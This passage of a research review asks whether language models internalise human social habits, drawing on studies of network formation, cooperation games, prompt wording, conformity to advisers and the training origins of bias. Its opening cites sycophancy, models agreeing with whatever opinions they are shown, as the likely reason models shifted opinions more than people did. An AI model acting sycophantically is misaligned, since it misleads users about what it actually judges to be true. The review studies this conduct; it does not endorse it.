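This result matches the first two predictions, since most models moved in the same direction as people but further. The result is harder to connect with the stereotype that Chang and colleagues found. If models reproduced a stereotype of Americans as bitterly divided, their characters should have been stubborn in arguments about immigration. Proma and colleagues instead suggest sycophancy as the explanation, meaning the tendency of AI assistants to agree with whatever opinions they are shown.

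The models also chose to follow people whose ratings were further from their own, with an average distance of about 1.14 points, compared with 0.95 for people. Two of the nine models that completed this stage, Llama 3 8B and 70B, were no further away than people were. The measure tends to overstate the models' distance for two reasons. It uses their first ratings, although most models had moved towards the others by the time they chose whom to follow. The models' first ratings also differed from people's, and the candidates' ratings came from the original participants, so a model that strongly disagreed with a statement might have found few candidates who shared that view.

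If the weaker homophily is real, a party label may call up a stereotype that an opinion about oil prices does not. Nobody has tested this by giving models the same candidates once with party labels and once with only their opinions.

### Groups that match and individuals that do not

Variety is easiest to study in games, where researchers can record many choices by each player. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma with models as the players. Each player had a fixed place in a network and chose in every round whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 points each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors got nothing. The prompt labelled the options green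 and brown to make the game harder to recognise.

The researchers tested nine models and selected a version of Llama 4 because its overall rate of cooperation was closest to people's. Much as in human groups, cooperation in the Llama groups fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and the type of network made little difference. The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets. In the shuffled networks, players got new neighbours every round.

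| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 4 neighbours each | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Fixed, 2 to 16 neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Shuffled, 4 neighbours each | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Shuffled, 2 to 16 neighbours | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

In the regular network, where every player had four neighbours, people varied more than twice as much as the model's agents. The agents' variation closely matched people's only in the fixed network where some players had many more neighbours than others. People varied about as much there as in the regular network, so their variation probably came from individual differences. The agents' variation may have come mainly from their positions in the network.

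The researchers chose Llama 4 because its average matched the human one, so that match is weak evidence that language models in general behave like human groups. Llama 4 also varied less between individuals than people did. This mismatch is more informative because the researchers didn't select the model for it, and the runner-up, Qwen3 32B, showed it too.

People and Llama 4 also responded differently to their neighbours. People cooperated more when more of their neighbours had just cooperated. Llama 4 usually did too, and its cooperation often rose more steeply. But in the fixed network with four neighbours each, a Llama 4 agent that had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more of its neighbours had cooperated. The stereotype view does not predict an effect opposite to the human one. The agent may simply have been calculating its payoff. In this game, defecting earns more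 than cooperating only against a cooperator, so a selfish player gains most by defecting when surrounded by cooperators.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, found a similar lack of variety in the centipede game. Two players take turns with a pot that starts at 40 points. On each turn, a player can end the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving the rest to the other, or pass, which adds 40 points to the pot and gives the other player the choice. If both players pass on all six turns, they split the pot equally in one version and get nothing in the other. About 160 people had played each version.

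The researchers recorded the exact probability that each of eight models gave to taking the pot at each turn. These probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while people's choices were far more mixed. People also played differently depending on how the game would end, but most models played both versions nearly the same way.

The models differed sharply in how often they took the pot. GPT-5.4 Nano took it almost every time, while GPT-5.1 always passed when the game could end in an equal split. GPT-5.4, which came out less than six months after GPT-5.1, almost always took the pot from the third turn onwards. If all these choices came from one stereotype in largely shared training text, they should have been more alike.

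Saponara and colleagues also asked the models to predict a participant's choice instead of making their own, and the results were similar. The models may be wrong about people, but even a perfect forecaster could give the same prediction for every participant. If 60% of people would take the pot, the best prediction for any one person is that they will take it. Asking what percentage of people would take it would be a better test of how accurate the models are about people.

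Models' ratings do not always vary less than people's. In Proma and colleagues' experiment, first ratings from the six models that reason before answering had an average standard deviation of 1.50, compared with 1.25 for people. Two thirds of the statements were false, and these models may have rejected the false ones more firmly than people did. That would make them better informed than the people whose roles they were playing, and no closer to a stereotype of them.

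### Better players than people

Some differences between models and people are not exaggerations of human behavior. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against a simple program, and a player could win by working out the pattern in its moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and found the patterns sooner. Still, both people and models did worse against more complicated programs.

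To find out how the players chose their moves, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and gradually improves computer programs. It searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The one for the Gemini models tracked how often each move followed every other move, and the one for GPT-5.1 was even more detailed. The program for people predicted the models' moves poorly, and vice versa.

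Wang and colleagues do not claim that these programs describe what happens inside a person or a model, and the human program describes an average player. The result is still a problem for any view that treats models as imitators. A model following a stereotype of human players might open with rock too often, a well-known human tendency. These models played to win, but the instructions rewarded winning and gave them no character to play, so the setup encouraged them to act like people less than the network experiments did.

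### What individual profiles restore

Defenders of the view that models absorb human habits can reply that models sometimes match people closely at the group level. GPT-3.5's networks had realistic shapes, Llama 4's cooperation followed the human curve, and Chang and colleagues describe even the political error as one of degree. In Papachristou and Yuan's survey, people and models also chose among friends in nearly the same proportions. The lack of variety may then come from the prompts, as it may partly have done in that survey.

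Saponara and colleagues tested this reply. The people in their experiment had also made six choices about dividing points with a stranger, a standard measure of how much they valued other people's gains. The researchers gave each model 56 sets of these choices, told it to act accordingly, and weighted the results by how common each set was among the participants. They measured error as the average difference between the model's and people's probability of taking the pot. On average, a model's error fell by 25% in the version that could end with nothing and by 36% in the version that could end in an equal split. The largest reduction was 70%.

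The models also used the profiles sensibly. The more a profile valued other people's gains, the less likely the model was to take the pot, except on the last turn of the version that ended with nothing, where passing would have hurt both players. In the original experiment, people who valued others' gains more also cooperated more. The models had to supply this connection between dividing points and playing the centipede game, because the profiles did not contain it.

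Even so, in the version of the game that could end with nothing, a player who tossed a coin at every turn behaved more like people than six of the eight models did. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people in the other version, but it had failed most of a comprehension test on the rules. Its result may therefore be due more to a lucky mix of answers than to an understanding of how generous people play.

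The kind of profile probably matters too. Proma and colleagues gave their models demographic details and personality scores, but no model's first ratings correlated above 0.31 with those of the people it was portraying. Six choices about sharing points are much more closely related to the centipede game than age and personality are to an opinion on immigration. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried the cruder remedy of adding random behaviour. When they replaced a fifth of their agents with ones that chose at random, some measures of variety improved, but the remaining agents still responded to their neighbours differently from people.

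The restored variety comes from the human data that researchers put into the prompt. It shows that models can work out how a person with given preferences might act, not that the models have those preferences. When Saponara and colleagues gave the models the sharing task without a profile, the answers changed with the order of the options and with whether the model was choosing or predicting.

### How much agreement the claim needs

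A model can exaggerate a social habit and still have internalised it. If a model befriends only members of its own party in every kind of task, the habit shapes its behaviour even though people are less strict about it. The exaggeration does raise doubts about where the habit came from, because it may reflect stereotyped descriptions of social life more than how people actually behave.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert claim that models "internalize and reproduce" human biases. To internalise them, a model must show biases in a consistent direction. To reproduce them, it must at least also have strong tendencies where people's are strong and weak ones where people's are weak. Chang and colleagues' results do not clearly meet the second standard. Political party dominated the model's networks, while race, which sharply divides Americans' friendships, mattered about as little as gender. Differences in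 the opportunity to form ties make this comparison with people somewhat uncertain.

Papachristou's description of models as the best available proxy for human behaviour sets a higher standard, and how high depends on the use. Someone who wants to know whether students prefer similar friends may need only the direction of the effect to be right. Someone simulating how a rumour crosses party lines also needs the size of the effect to be right, because a rumour that starts among Democrats can never reach a Republican if the network has split in two. Someone studying how a few unusual people change a group needs the model to capture how much people vary, which averages conceal.

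Defenders could explain all these errors by saying that the models absorbed human habits imperfectly, but that explanation would fit almost any result if it covers both too strong an effect of politics and too weak an effect of race. They could make the claim testable again by saying in advance which tendencies the training text should strengthen and which it should weaken. For instance, they could count how often people in that text befriend someone of another party or race, and how often writers merely comment on such friendships, then check which count better predicts the models' choices.

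## Does social wording change what a model does?

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert wrote their prompt in familiar social terms because they expected those terms to activate what the model had learned about human behaviour. If they are right, the model's choices should differ when the same task is worded neutrally, and they should be closer to people's choices with the social wording. A difference alone would not show that they are right, because a model's choices may also change with rewordings that people would ignore.

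Each rival explanation implies a different result. A model that responds only to the numbers and names in a prompt should make the same choices as long as those don't change. A model that recognises experiments should change its choices when new wording hides or reveals the experiment, even if people would not react to that wording. A model that repeats a stereotype should react to social wording as strongly as people think they would, which may be more or less than they actually do.

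### A clean test for networks

A clean test would give the model two versions of the network task, one about members and their connections and one about items and their counts, with the same names, numbers, order and answer format. If the model picked the highest count in 90% of the prompts about members and 50% of the prompts about items, the social wording would have changed its choices, and the next step would be to test whether people's choices changed in the same way. If the model picked the highest count 90% of the time in both versions, the social wording would have made no difference.

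Each version would need several phrasings, to show how much a model's choices vary when only incidental words change. The homophily test would also need new labels, because "liberal" and "conservative" make even a list of items social. Invented labels such as "type A" and "type B" could appear in both versions.

No one seems to have run such a test for network formation yet. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, De Marzo and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and Kilaru and colleagues all kept a social setting throughout. Papachristou and Yuan did too, even when they switched from friendship to company networks.

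Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, made a smaller change to the wording of a network task. Their 100 agents posted, reposted and replied on a simulated social network for 15 rounds. Some prompts described the agent in a bulleted list, with its opinion on AI regulation given as a number from −2 to 2 and a key to the numbers. Others gave the same facts in prose, with the opinion in words. Prose made GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash respond more often to agents with a different opinion, by 5 and 2 percentage points respectively. It made Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash do so less often, by 1 and 7 points. If a more natural description triggered a human habit that all the models shared, they should have moved in the same direction.

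### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports the best-known human result on wording. American students, and in a second experiment Israeli pilots, played a Prisoner's Dilemma over several rounds. The payoffs were the same for everyone, but some players were told it was the "Community Game" and others that it was the "Wall Street Game". According to the figures usually quoted, about two thirds of the students cooperated in the "Community Game" and about one third in the "Wall Street Game".

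The researchers also asked people to predict how the players would behave. Players' reputations did not help distinguish cooperators from defectors, and the name of the game affected their behavior far more than people had predicted.

This underestimate could help distinguish two of the views. A model that learned how people behave should react strongly to the name, while one that learned what people believe about behaviour should react too weakly. But the experiment is famous, so a model might recall its result. A fair test would need new names and a new group of people to play the game under them.

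### Habit, information and signal

A game's name can affect a player in several ways. It can call up a habit, so that someone who hears "community" cooperates as they would with neighbours. If both players hear the name, it can also give each some reason to expect the other to cooperate, which makes cooperating more worthwhile over several rounds. Finally, it can hint that the experimenter wants players to cooperate.

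All three could affect a language model. To react to information, a model would still need some knowledge of people, such as that players on Wall Street are likely to be selfish. But a model that uses that knowledge to work out its best move has not necessarily absorbed anyone's habits. To react to a signal, a model need only work out what the user would like, which post-training may encourage.

### One game under several stories

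Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, cited the Wall Street result as a reason to test whether a game's payoffs or its story influences a model more. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all of which are now obsolete. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the stories included dealing with a diplomatic relation and a casual friend. GPT-3.5 reacted strongly to the story and showed little grasp of the payoffs, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 adjusted to both.

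*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reports that a story about sharing with friends increased cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with a business story, across three models and four games. This figure comes from rates reconstructed from published research, not from a new experiment, and includes a 30% reduction for caution. It is evidence that social wording affected the models behind those rates.

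Ye and colleagues ran new experiments with four models from 2025. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma under one of three descriptions, all with the same payoffs. The standard version named the game and called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moral version didn't name the game and offered a choice between cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting them for personal gain. The risk version described cooperating as safer but vulnerable, and defecting as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

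In separate runs, the researchers kept the game the same and changed only the layout of the agent's character description. The character was a strategic player who looks for patterns to exploit, and the description came as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. These are the changes in cooperation, in percentage points:

| Model | Moral instead of standard | Risk instead of standard | List instead of prose | Table instead of prose |
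|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 | +4.7 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +3.3 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −7.5 | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 | −6.7 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The moral wording had a large effect only on GPT-5.2, which cooperated more. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports that people also cooperate more when the options have moral labels. DeepSeek's increase was small but statistically significant, and the changes for Claude and Gemini could be chance. Even for GPT-5.2, a social habit absorbed in pretraining is only one possible cause. The model may also have cooperated more because the label "Exploit the other person for personal gain" makes it clear which option is the bad one, or because the game is a little harder to recognise without the words "Prisoner's Dilemma".

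The risk wording gives misleading information. In this game a defector always earns at least 1 point, while a cooperator may earn nothing, so defecting is the safer choice.

Layout is the bigger problem for anyone studying social wording. Turning a paragraph into a list reduced GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98% to 23%, about four times the effect of the moral wording. The list may have made the instructions to exploit the opponent more prominent, but a table with nearly the same instructions made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 in these games. Researchers who compare one social prompt with one neutral prompt could easily mistake an effect of layout for an effect of the story.

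The two sets of runs are also hard to reconcile. In one set, GPT-5.2 cooperated with the prose character 98% of the time. In the other, the moral wording raised cooperation with the same character by 19 points, so cooperation in the standard version can have been at most 81%. Some further difference between the runs must have lowered it.

The size of an effect also depends on the opponent. When GPT-5.2 played against programs with fixed strategies, the moral wording changed its cooperation by about 12 points on average, whether up or down, compared with 19 points against a copy of itself. Replacing prose with a table changed cooperation by about 59 points against the programs but only 1 point against a copy.

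### Adding a story to bare payoffs

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared bare payoffs with detailed stories that GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons or race ahead of a rival state, and the outcomes follow the pattern of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Across 490 such stories and 15 models, two copies of the same model both cooperated 47% of the time. When given only the payoffs, models chose the textbook solution, in which both defect, about 91% of the time.

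The comparison shows that models do not respond to payoffs alone, but it does not isolate the effect of social wording. An arms race can kill people who are not players in the game, and a table of points leaves them out. A model that cooperates to protect those people is responding to the extra information in the story, not just its wording. Claude Opus 4.5 reached joint cooperation in 98% of the stories, GPT-5.2 in 59% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Differences this large are hard to explain if the stories trigger habits that all these models absorbed from similar text.

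Cobben and colleagues also tested the same stories with numerical payoffs added. The share of socially best outcomes fell by an average of about 11 percentage points across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is disastrous for both players. The researchers suggest that visible payoffs prompt more self-interested reasoning. This fits the recognition view fairly well, because numbers make a story look more like a game theory exercise. But the effect was concentrated in certain models, including the GPT-5 family, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others hardly changed.

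Most models now behave predictably in games without social wording. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time in the standard single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt gave a score for how similar the other player was, six of the nine models cooperated more as the score rose, going from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%.

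There is a strategic reason to cooperate more with similar players, even though it looks like homophily. If an opponent will make the same choice, a player does better by cooperating, because either both cooperate or both defect. Models also followed this logic more closely when they reasoned for longer, which suggests calculation more than habit. Yet some cooperated significantly less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. If the two descriptions are equivalent, strategic reasoning cannot explain that change, so it is one of the clearer signs that wording itself affects what models do.

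The word "community" has had less effect on models than on the players of the Community Game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project in which members make investments. Llama 3.3 70B contributed a lot with either wording. OpenAI's o1-mini gave moderately more in the community version but still tended to keep its money. The researchers concluded that strategic calculation mattered more than phrasing. However, Llama had little room to give more, and the community version added another social cue by renaming the group that punishes free riders "Accountable".

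### Advice from friends, experts and other models

Experiments on advice can change a single social word in the prompt. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, general reasoning and morality. The prompt added, for example, that nine domain experts had all answered "no". Other versions attributed the same answer to friends or to other language models. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so experts were no more reliable than friends.

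When nine advisers recommended a wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave that answer 37% of the time if the advisers were experts and 16% if they were other language models. Without advice, the models were wrong on 10% to 12% of these questions. The gap between experts and language models was similar for reasoning (39% against 16%) and morality (64% against 39%). Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

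In a second experiment, a person and a language model disagreed. The models rarely changed their original answer, but when they did, they sided with a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question, and with a friend in 28% to 40%.

Bajaj and Tiganj interpret the results as pure sensitivity to the source's label, since the advice was uninformative on average. But each prompt was separate, so a model could not learn that these experts were right only half the time. Experts usually know more than friends, so the label was informative given only the prompt, and trusting experts more was reasonable. The result for friends is more revealing. If social words triggered a human tendency to go along with friends, "friends" should have had more influence than "other LLMs", but it did not. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show how people would have weighed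 the same advice.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) removed this ambiguity by stating how reliable each source was. Nine models acted as doctors, defence lawyers or investment analysts. Each received its own clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, labelled as human or AI. Within each task, clues and advisers were equally accurate.

The researchers wanted to separate informational influence, in which others' choices serve as evidence, from normative influence, in which people conform to gain approval. They estimated how much weight the models gave each source. The correct weight under probability theory is 1, and a higher weight means the model relied on the source too much. The last column, calculated from the weights, shows how accurate an adviser would have to be to justify the influence that human advisers had.

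| Task | Stated accuracy | Own clue | Human advisers | AI advisers | Accuracy implied for human advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 65% |

When the prompt stated how accurate the advisers were, the model gave human and AI advisers almost exactly the same weight in every task.

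The researchers attribute the high weights in the legal task to something like normative influence, which they expected to appear when information is poor. The implied accuracies suggest a simpler explanation, because the models treated weak advisers as slightly better than they were and strong ones as somewhat worse, as if they only partly took the stated percentages into account. This would produce a weight above 1 in the legal task without any social pressure. However, the legal task was also the only one with 55% accuracy, so the courtroom story could be responsible. Testing each story at all three accuracy levels would show whether the story or the accuracy level produced the high weights.

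### Social detail without human results

Adding social information can even make a model behave less like people. In *Examining the Role of Relationship Alignment in Large Language Models*, Altenburger, Jiang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 665,000 public Facebook posts and comments. They measured how the tone of a comment varied with the age and gender of the commenter and the poster, and with how close the two were. They then had Llama 3 70B write comments on 10,000 posts, with or without these details in the prompt.

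Without the social details, a human comment that scored 10% higher for a tone such as humour or worry corresponded to a model comment that scored about 4% higher. Adding the details slightly weakened this match on average, although the difference was not clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers also compared how tone depended on each social detail in human and model comments. Adding the details significantly changed 21 of these 64 relationships, and 17 of those 21 moved further from the human pattern.

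Mentioning friendship caused the largest errors. Altenburger and colleagues suggest that the model exaggerates what friendship implies, while the post already contains subtler clues about the relationship. This is close to what the stereotype view predicts. Both versions of the prompt described a Facebook user replying to another user and asked for a comment suited to their relationship, so the experiment tested the effect of adding explicit labels to a situation that was already social. It does not show that social wording in general has no benefit.

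In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed different social openings before programming problems, which have no social content, and compared the results with those from a plain request. The openings used tactics that people try on colleagues, including flattery, appeals to friendship, promises of credit and threats. They cite research on people that found that reasons, inspiration and flattery tend to improve work, while pressure makes it worse.

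Five models with downloadable weights matched only part of this pattern. On self-contained puzzles, threats led to slightly fewer correct programs and slightly more security warnings than the plain request. None of the tactics that help people made the programs significantly more correct. When the models repaired real software, no tactic significantly affected correctness.

Deaconu and colleagues suggest that demanding language may go with hasty replies in the training text, so a threat makes such a reply more likely. They do not think the models feel pressured. On this account, the threat would trigger a pattern learned from human writing. But a threat also adds irrelevant sentences to the prompt, which could explain the effect instead. Friendlier openings brought no benefit, which makes it less likely that models have a general human-like response to social wording.

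### Designs that separate the three

An experiment can state the relevant facts in every version of the prompt, so that the social wording gives the model no extra information about them. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* did this with accuracy. To test the Community and Wall Street names, the prompt could say that the other player is a program that never sees the name, and give the program's exact rule. If the name still affected cooperation, the model could not be using it to predict the other player's moves.

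To tell whether a model is applying a social habit or responding to approving words, researchers need stories in which the two would lead to different choices. They could describe the cooperative option as "covering for each other" in a story about friends and as "keeping your word" in a story about rival firms. A model that responds to the approving words should cooperate more in the business story, while one that applies the habits of friendship should still cooperate more with friends. Researchers could also ask a fresh copy of the model which answer each prompt seems to favour, then check whether the original model's choices match its answers.

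The same precautions would improve the test with members and items. In both versions of the prompt, the researchers could state that every pick earns one point, so that a high count gives no advantage, and that they have no preferred answer. If a model then favoured high counts among members but not among items across several phrasings, and people also treated the two lists differently, a social habit would be the most likely explanation.

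## Do the habits come from pretraining or from later training?

If social wording changes a model's choices, the model could have learned to respond to it in either pretraining or post-training. Testing the finished assistant cannot show which, because an assistant that befriends popular members would give the same answers either way.

Researchers can instead vary one stage of training and keep the other fixed. The simplest design compares a base model with the assistant built from it. If both show a habit, post-training was not needed to produce it. A habit found only in the assistant is harder to interpret, because the base model may have the same tendency but fail to answer the question. Researchers can also swap the post-training data of two base models and test whether each new assistant's habits come from its base model or from the data. The most direct design changes the pretraining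 text, but training a large model from scratch is very expensive.

### Exchanging the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the instruction data of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo is usually tuned on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, which combines more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, which produced twelve models. The seed sets the order of the training examples and some of the starting values, so differences between seeds show how much of a result is due to chance.

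They then measured 32 cognitive biases, mostly with pairs of prompts that differ in one biasing detail. In one example, a manager has to decide how much testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure, and one version of the prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. A model that chooses a higher share than it does without that question shows anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias and negative values mean the opposite of the human bias.

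Some biases were near zero with one seed and strong with another. When averaged over the three seeds, the biases partly matched those of the original developers' assistants, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns of scores by treating each model's scores as a point in space and checking which points lay close together. The models grouped by base model more than by instruction data. A program that wasn't given the models' origins sorted them into two groups, which matched the division by base model with only two exceptions. Six assistants that other developers had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning only adjusts them.

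The groups overlap a great deal, however. On average, two models with the same base were only about 11% closer than two models with different bases, and sharing instruction data brought models about 4% closer. The base model mattered more than the instruction data, but most of the distance between models remained even when they shared a base.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture too. On some tests, the biases appeared only after tuning. For example, both base models scored close to zero on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, while their original assistants showed clear effects. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a latent bias that tuning brings out, but a base model might also score near zero because it answers test questions badly.

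### The social biases among the 32

Five of the 32 biases directly concern other people's choices, groups or approval: the bandwagon effect (doing something because others do), in-group bias, dismissing ideas from outside one's group, stereotyping, and giving socially acceptable answers. A looser count would add two errors in judging people, the halo effect and the fundamental attribution error.

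Only two of these closely resemble the habits in the network experiments. The bandwagon effect is similar to choosing popular members, and in-group bias to choosing similar ones. These are the scores for each of the three seeds:

| Base model | Instruction data | In-group bias | Bandwagon effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.04, 0.35, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.27, −0.02 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.42, 0.11, 0.40 | 0.12, −0.01, 0.23 |
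| T5 | Flan | −0.04, −0.08, 0.67 | −0.05, 0.05, 0.03 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.71 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.31 |

In-group bias averages 0.22 for the OLMo models and 0.34 for the T5 models, but T5 tuned on Flan ranged from −0.08 to 0.67 depending only on the seed. The bandwagon effect averages 0.10 for OLMo and 0.08 for T5. By contrast, one measure of belief bias was negative in all six OLMo models and positive in all six T5 models. The overall result therefore does not hold for in-group bias or the bandwagon effect, the two social biases. Pretraining may still be their source, because two base models trained on human text could have acquired them equally, and this experiment can only detect differences between base models.

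### Completing "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2023, later published in *Nature Computational Science*), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". A program then classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. In the pooled results, "we" sentences had 93% higher odds of being positive than "they" sentences, while "they" sentences had 115% higher odds of being negative. In human writing from four collections of web text used for pretraining, the figures were 68% and 69%.

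Instruction-tuned models generally showed less of this bias than base models. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because many tuned models repeated themselves unless the researchers added a random sentence from the web to the prompt. When Hu and colleagues compared base and tuned models of the same size, the tuned ones were significantly less negative about "they" but not significantly less positive about "we".

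The researchers then continued training models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. Before this training, "we" sentences had 86% higher odds of being positive than "they" sentences, and afterward 361% higher. "They" sentences had 82% higher odds of being negative than "we" sentences before the training, and 550% higher afterward. When the researchers removed positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the tweets, the smallest GPT-2 model ended up about as biased as before the extra training, or less.

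This is good evidence that favouritism in text can produce favouritism in a model's writing, because the researchers changed only the text. But they changed it after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the bias in the original models.

A model can learn to write favourably after "We are" without becoming more likely to choose a partner from its own group. On the web, the phrase often begins a company's description of itself, and one GPT-2 model wrote about "a group of talented young people".

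### Changing the pretraining text

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared 25 small models that their developers had pretrained on different text with otherwise identical settings. They measured stereotypes by giving each model pairs of sentences, such as one that calls the people of a country lazy and one that calls them diligent. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

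Removing Reddit from the training text brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but it raised race scores on one and lowered them on the other. Across different mixes of two large text collections, the overall score on one test ranged only from about 61% to 63.5%. Stereotypes therefore seem to come from many kinds of text, and removing one source does not get rid of them.

Yahia and colleagues also followed models through training. In OLMo 2 1B, stereotype scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then changed little for the rest of training, including post-training. From early on, the model tended to favour a stereotype more when its words appeared together more often in the pretraining text.

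This supports a pretraining origin for stereotypes, which matters for the view that models repeat a stereotype of social life. It is weaker evidence about social heuristics, because a model can assign a high probability to a sentence without acting on it. The training stages can also overlap, since one of the pretraining collections, Dolma 1.7, already contains Flan, the instruction data that Itzhak and colleagues used for tuning.

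### Predicting what people will do in games

Comparisons based on games are closer to social choice. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on how well they predicted human decisions. Each model received the rules, the game so far and the beginning of an answer, so even a base model only had to supply the next word. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each option and measured how well these probabilities correlated with people's choices.

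The table shows how many times each kind of model predicted better, leaving out pairs that gave unreliable answers or predicted poorly:

| Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
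| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In games with several rounds, base models predicted human choices better than the versions given later training in 213 of 235 comparisons. Base models still did better by about five to one when both versions received prompts in the same format, and asking the models to predict what a human would do did not remove this advantage.

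Shapira and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which rewards the fair and cooperative answers that people approve of. This shifts a model towards behaviour that people endorse and away from the bluffing and retaliation that they also engage in. In simple games, people follow theory's recommendations more closely, so the shift improves predictions of their behaviour.

A less social explanation could be that base models learn to continue patterns in text, so they were better at continuing a player's own pattern. Their advantage appeared only once the prompt contained some of the player's earlier moves. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models were better in 61 comparisons and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models were better in 82 and post-trained models in 4. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the earlier moves with another player's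 and seeing whether the advantage disappears.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base models with their post-trained versions on transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The base models gave higher probability to people's actual responses in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in reasoning. But for instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models continued to improve at predicting people's responses.

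These transcripts cover whole sessions, so they include each participant's earlier responses. This might explain why base models did better than post-trained models here even on one-person tasks, while post-trained models predicted lottery choices better in Shapira and colleagues' study.

Post-training does not have to make models less human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further on human choices from some of these experiments. This training improved its predictions of people's behavior, even on new tasks. In *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), training on economics problems instead made a small model play game-theoretic solutions more often, including in games it was not trained on.

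The two large comparisons did not include network formation, but they suggest a possible reason for the extreme results there. Most of the network evidence comes from post-trained assistants, which often chose the most popular member every time or linked almost entirely within one party. Ansari found that instruction tuning concentrates a model's choices when it picks random numbers, and it may do the same when a model picks friends. Researchers could check by giving a base model the list of members as an unfinished transcript and recording the probability of each name. If the base model mildly preferred popular members and the assistant built from it always chose the most popular one, post-training would have exaggerated a preference learned in pretraining.

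### Reasoning and cooperation

Post-training teaches many newer assistants to write out their reasoning before answering. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether this makes them less cooperative. In their public goods game, each of four players either kept 100 points or contributed them all, and a contributor got back only 50 of them.

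GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly. When the researchers had it write 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed 33% of the time. They also compared models with and without built-in reasoning from four companies. These are the percentages of cooperative choices in 100 trials:

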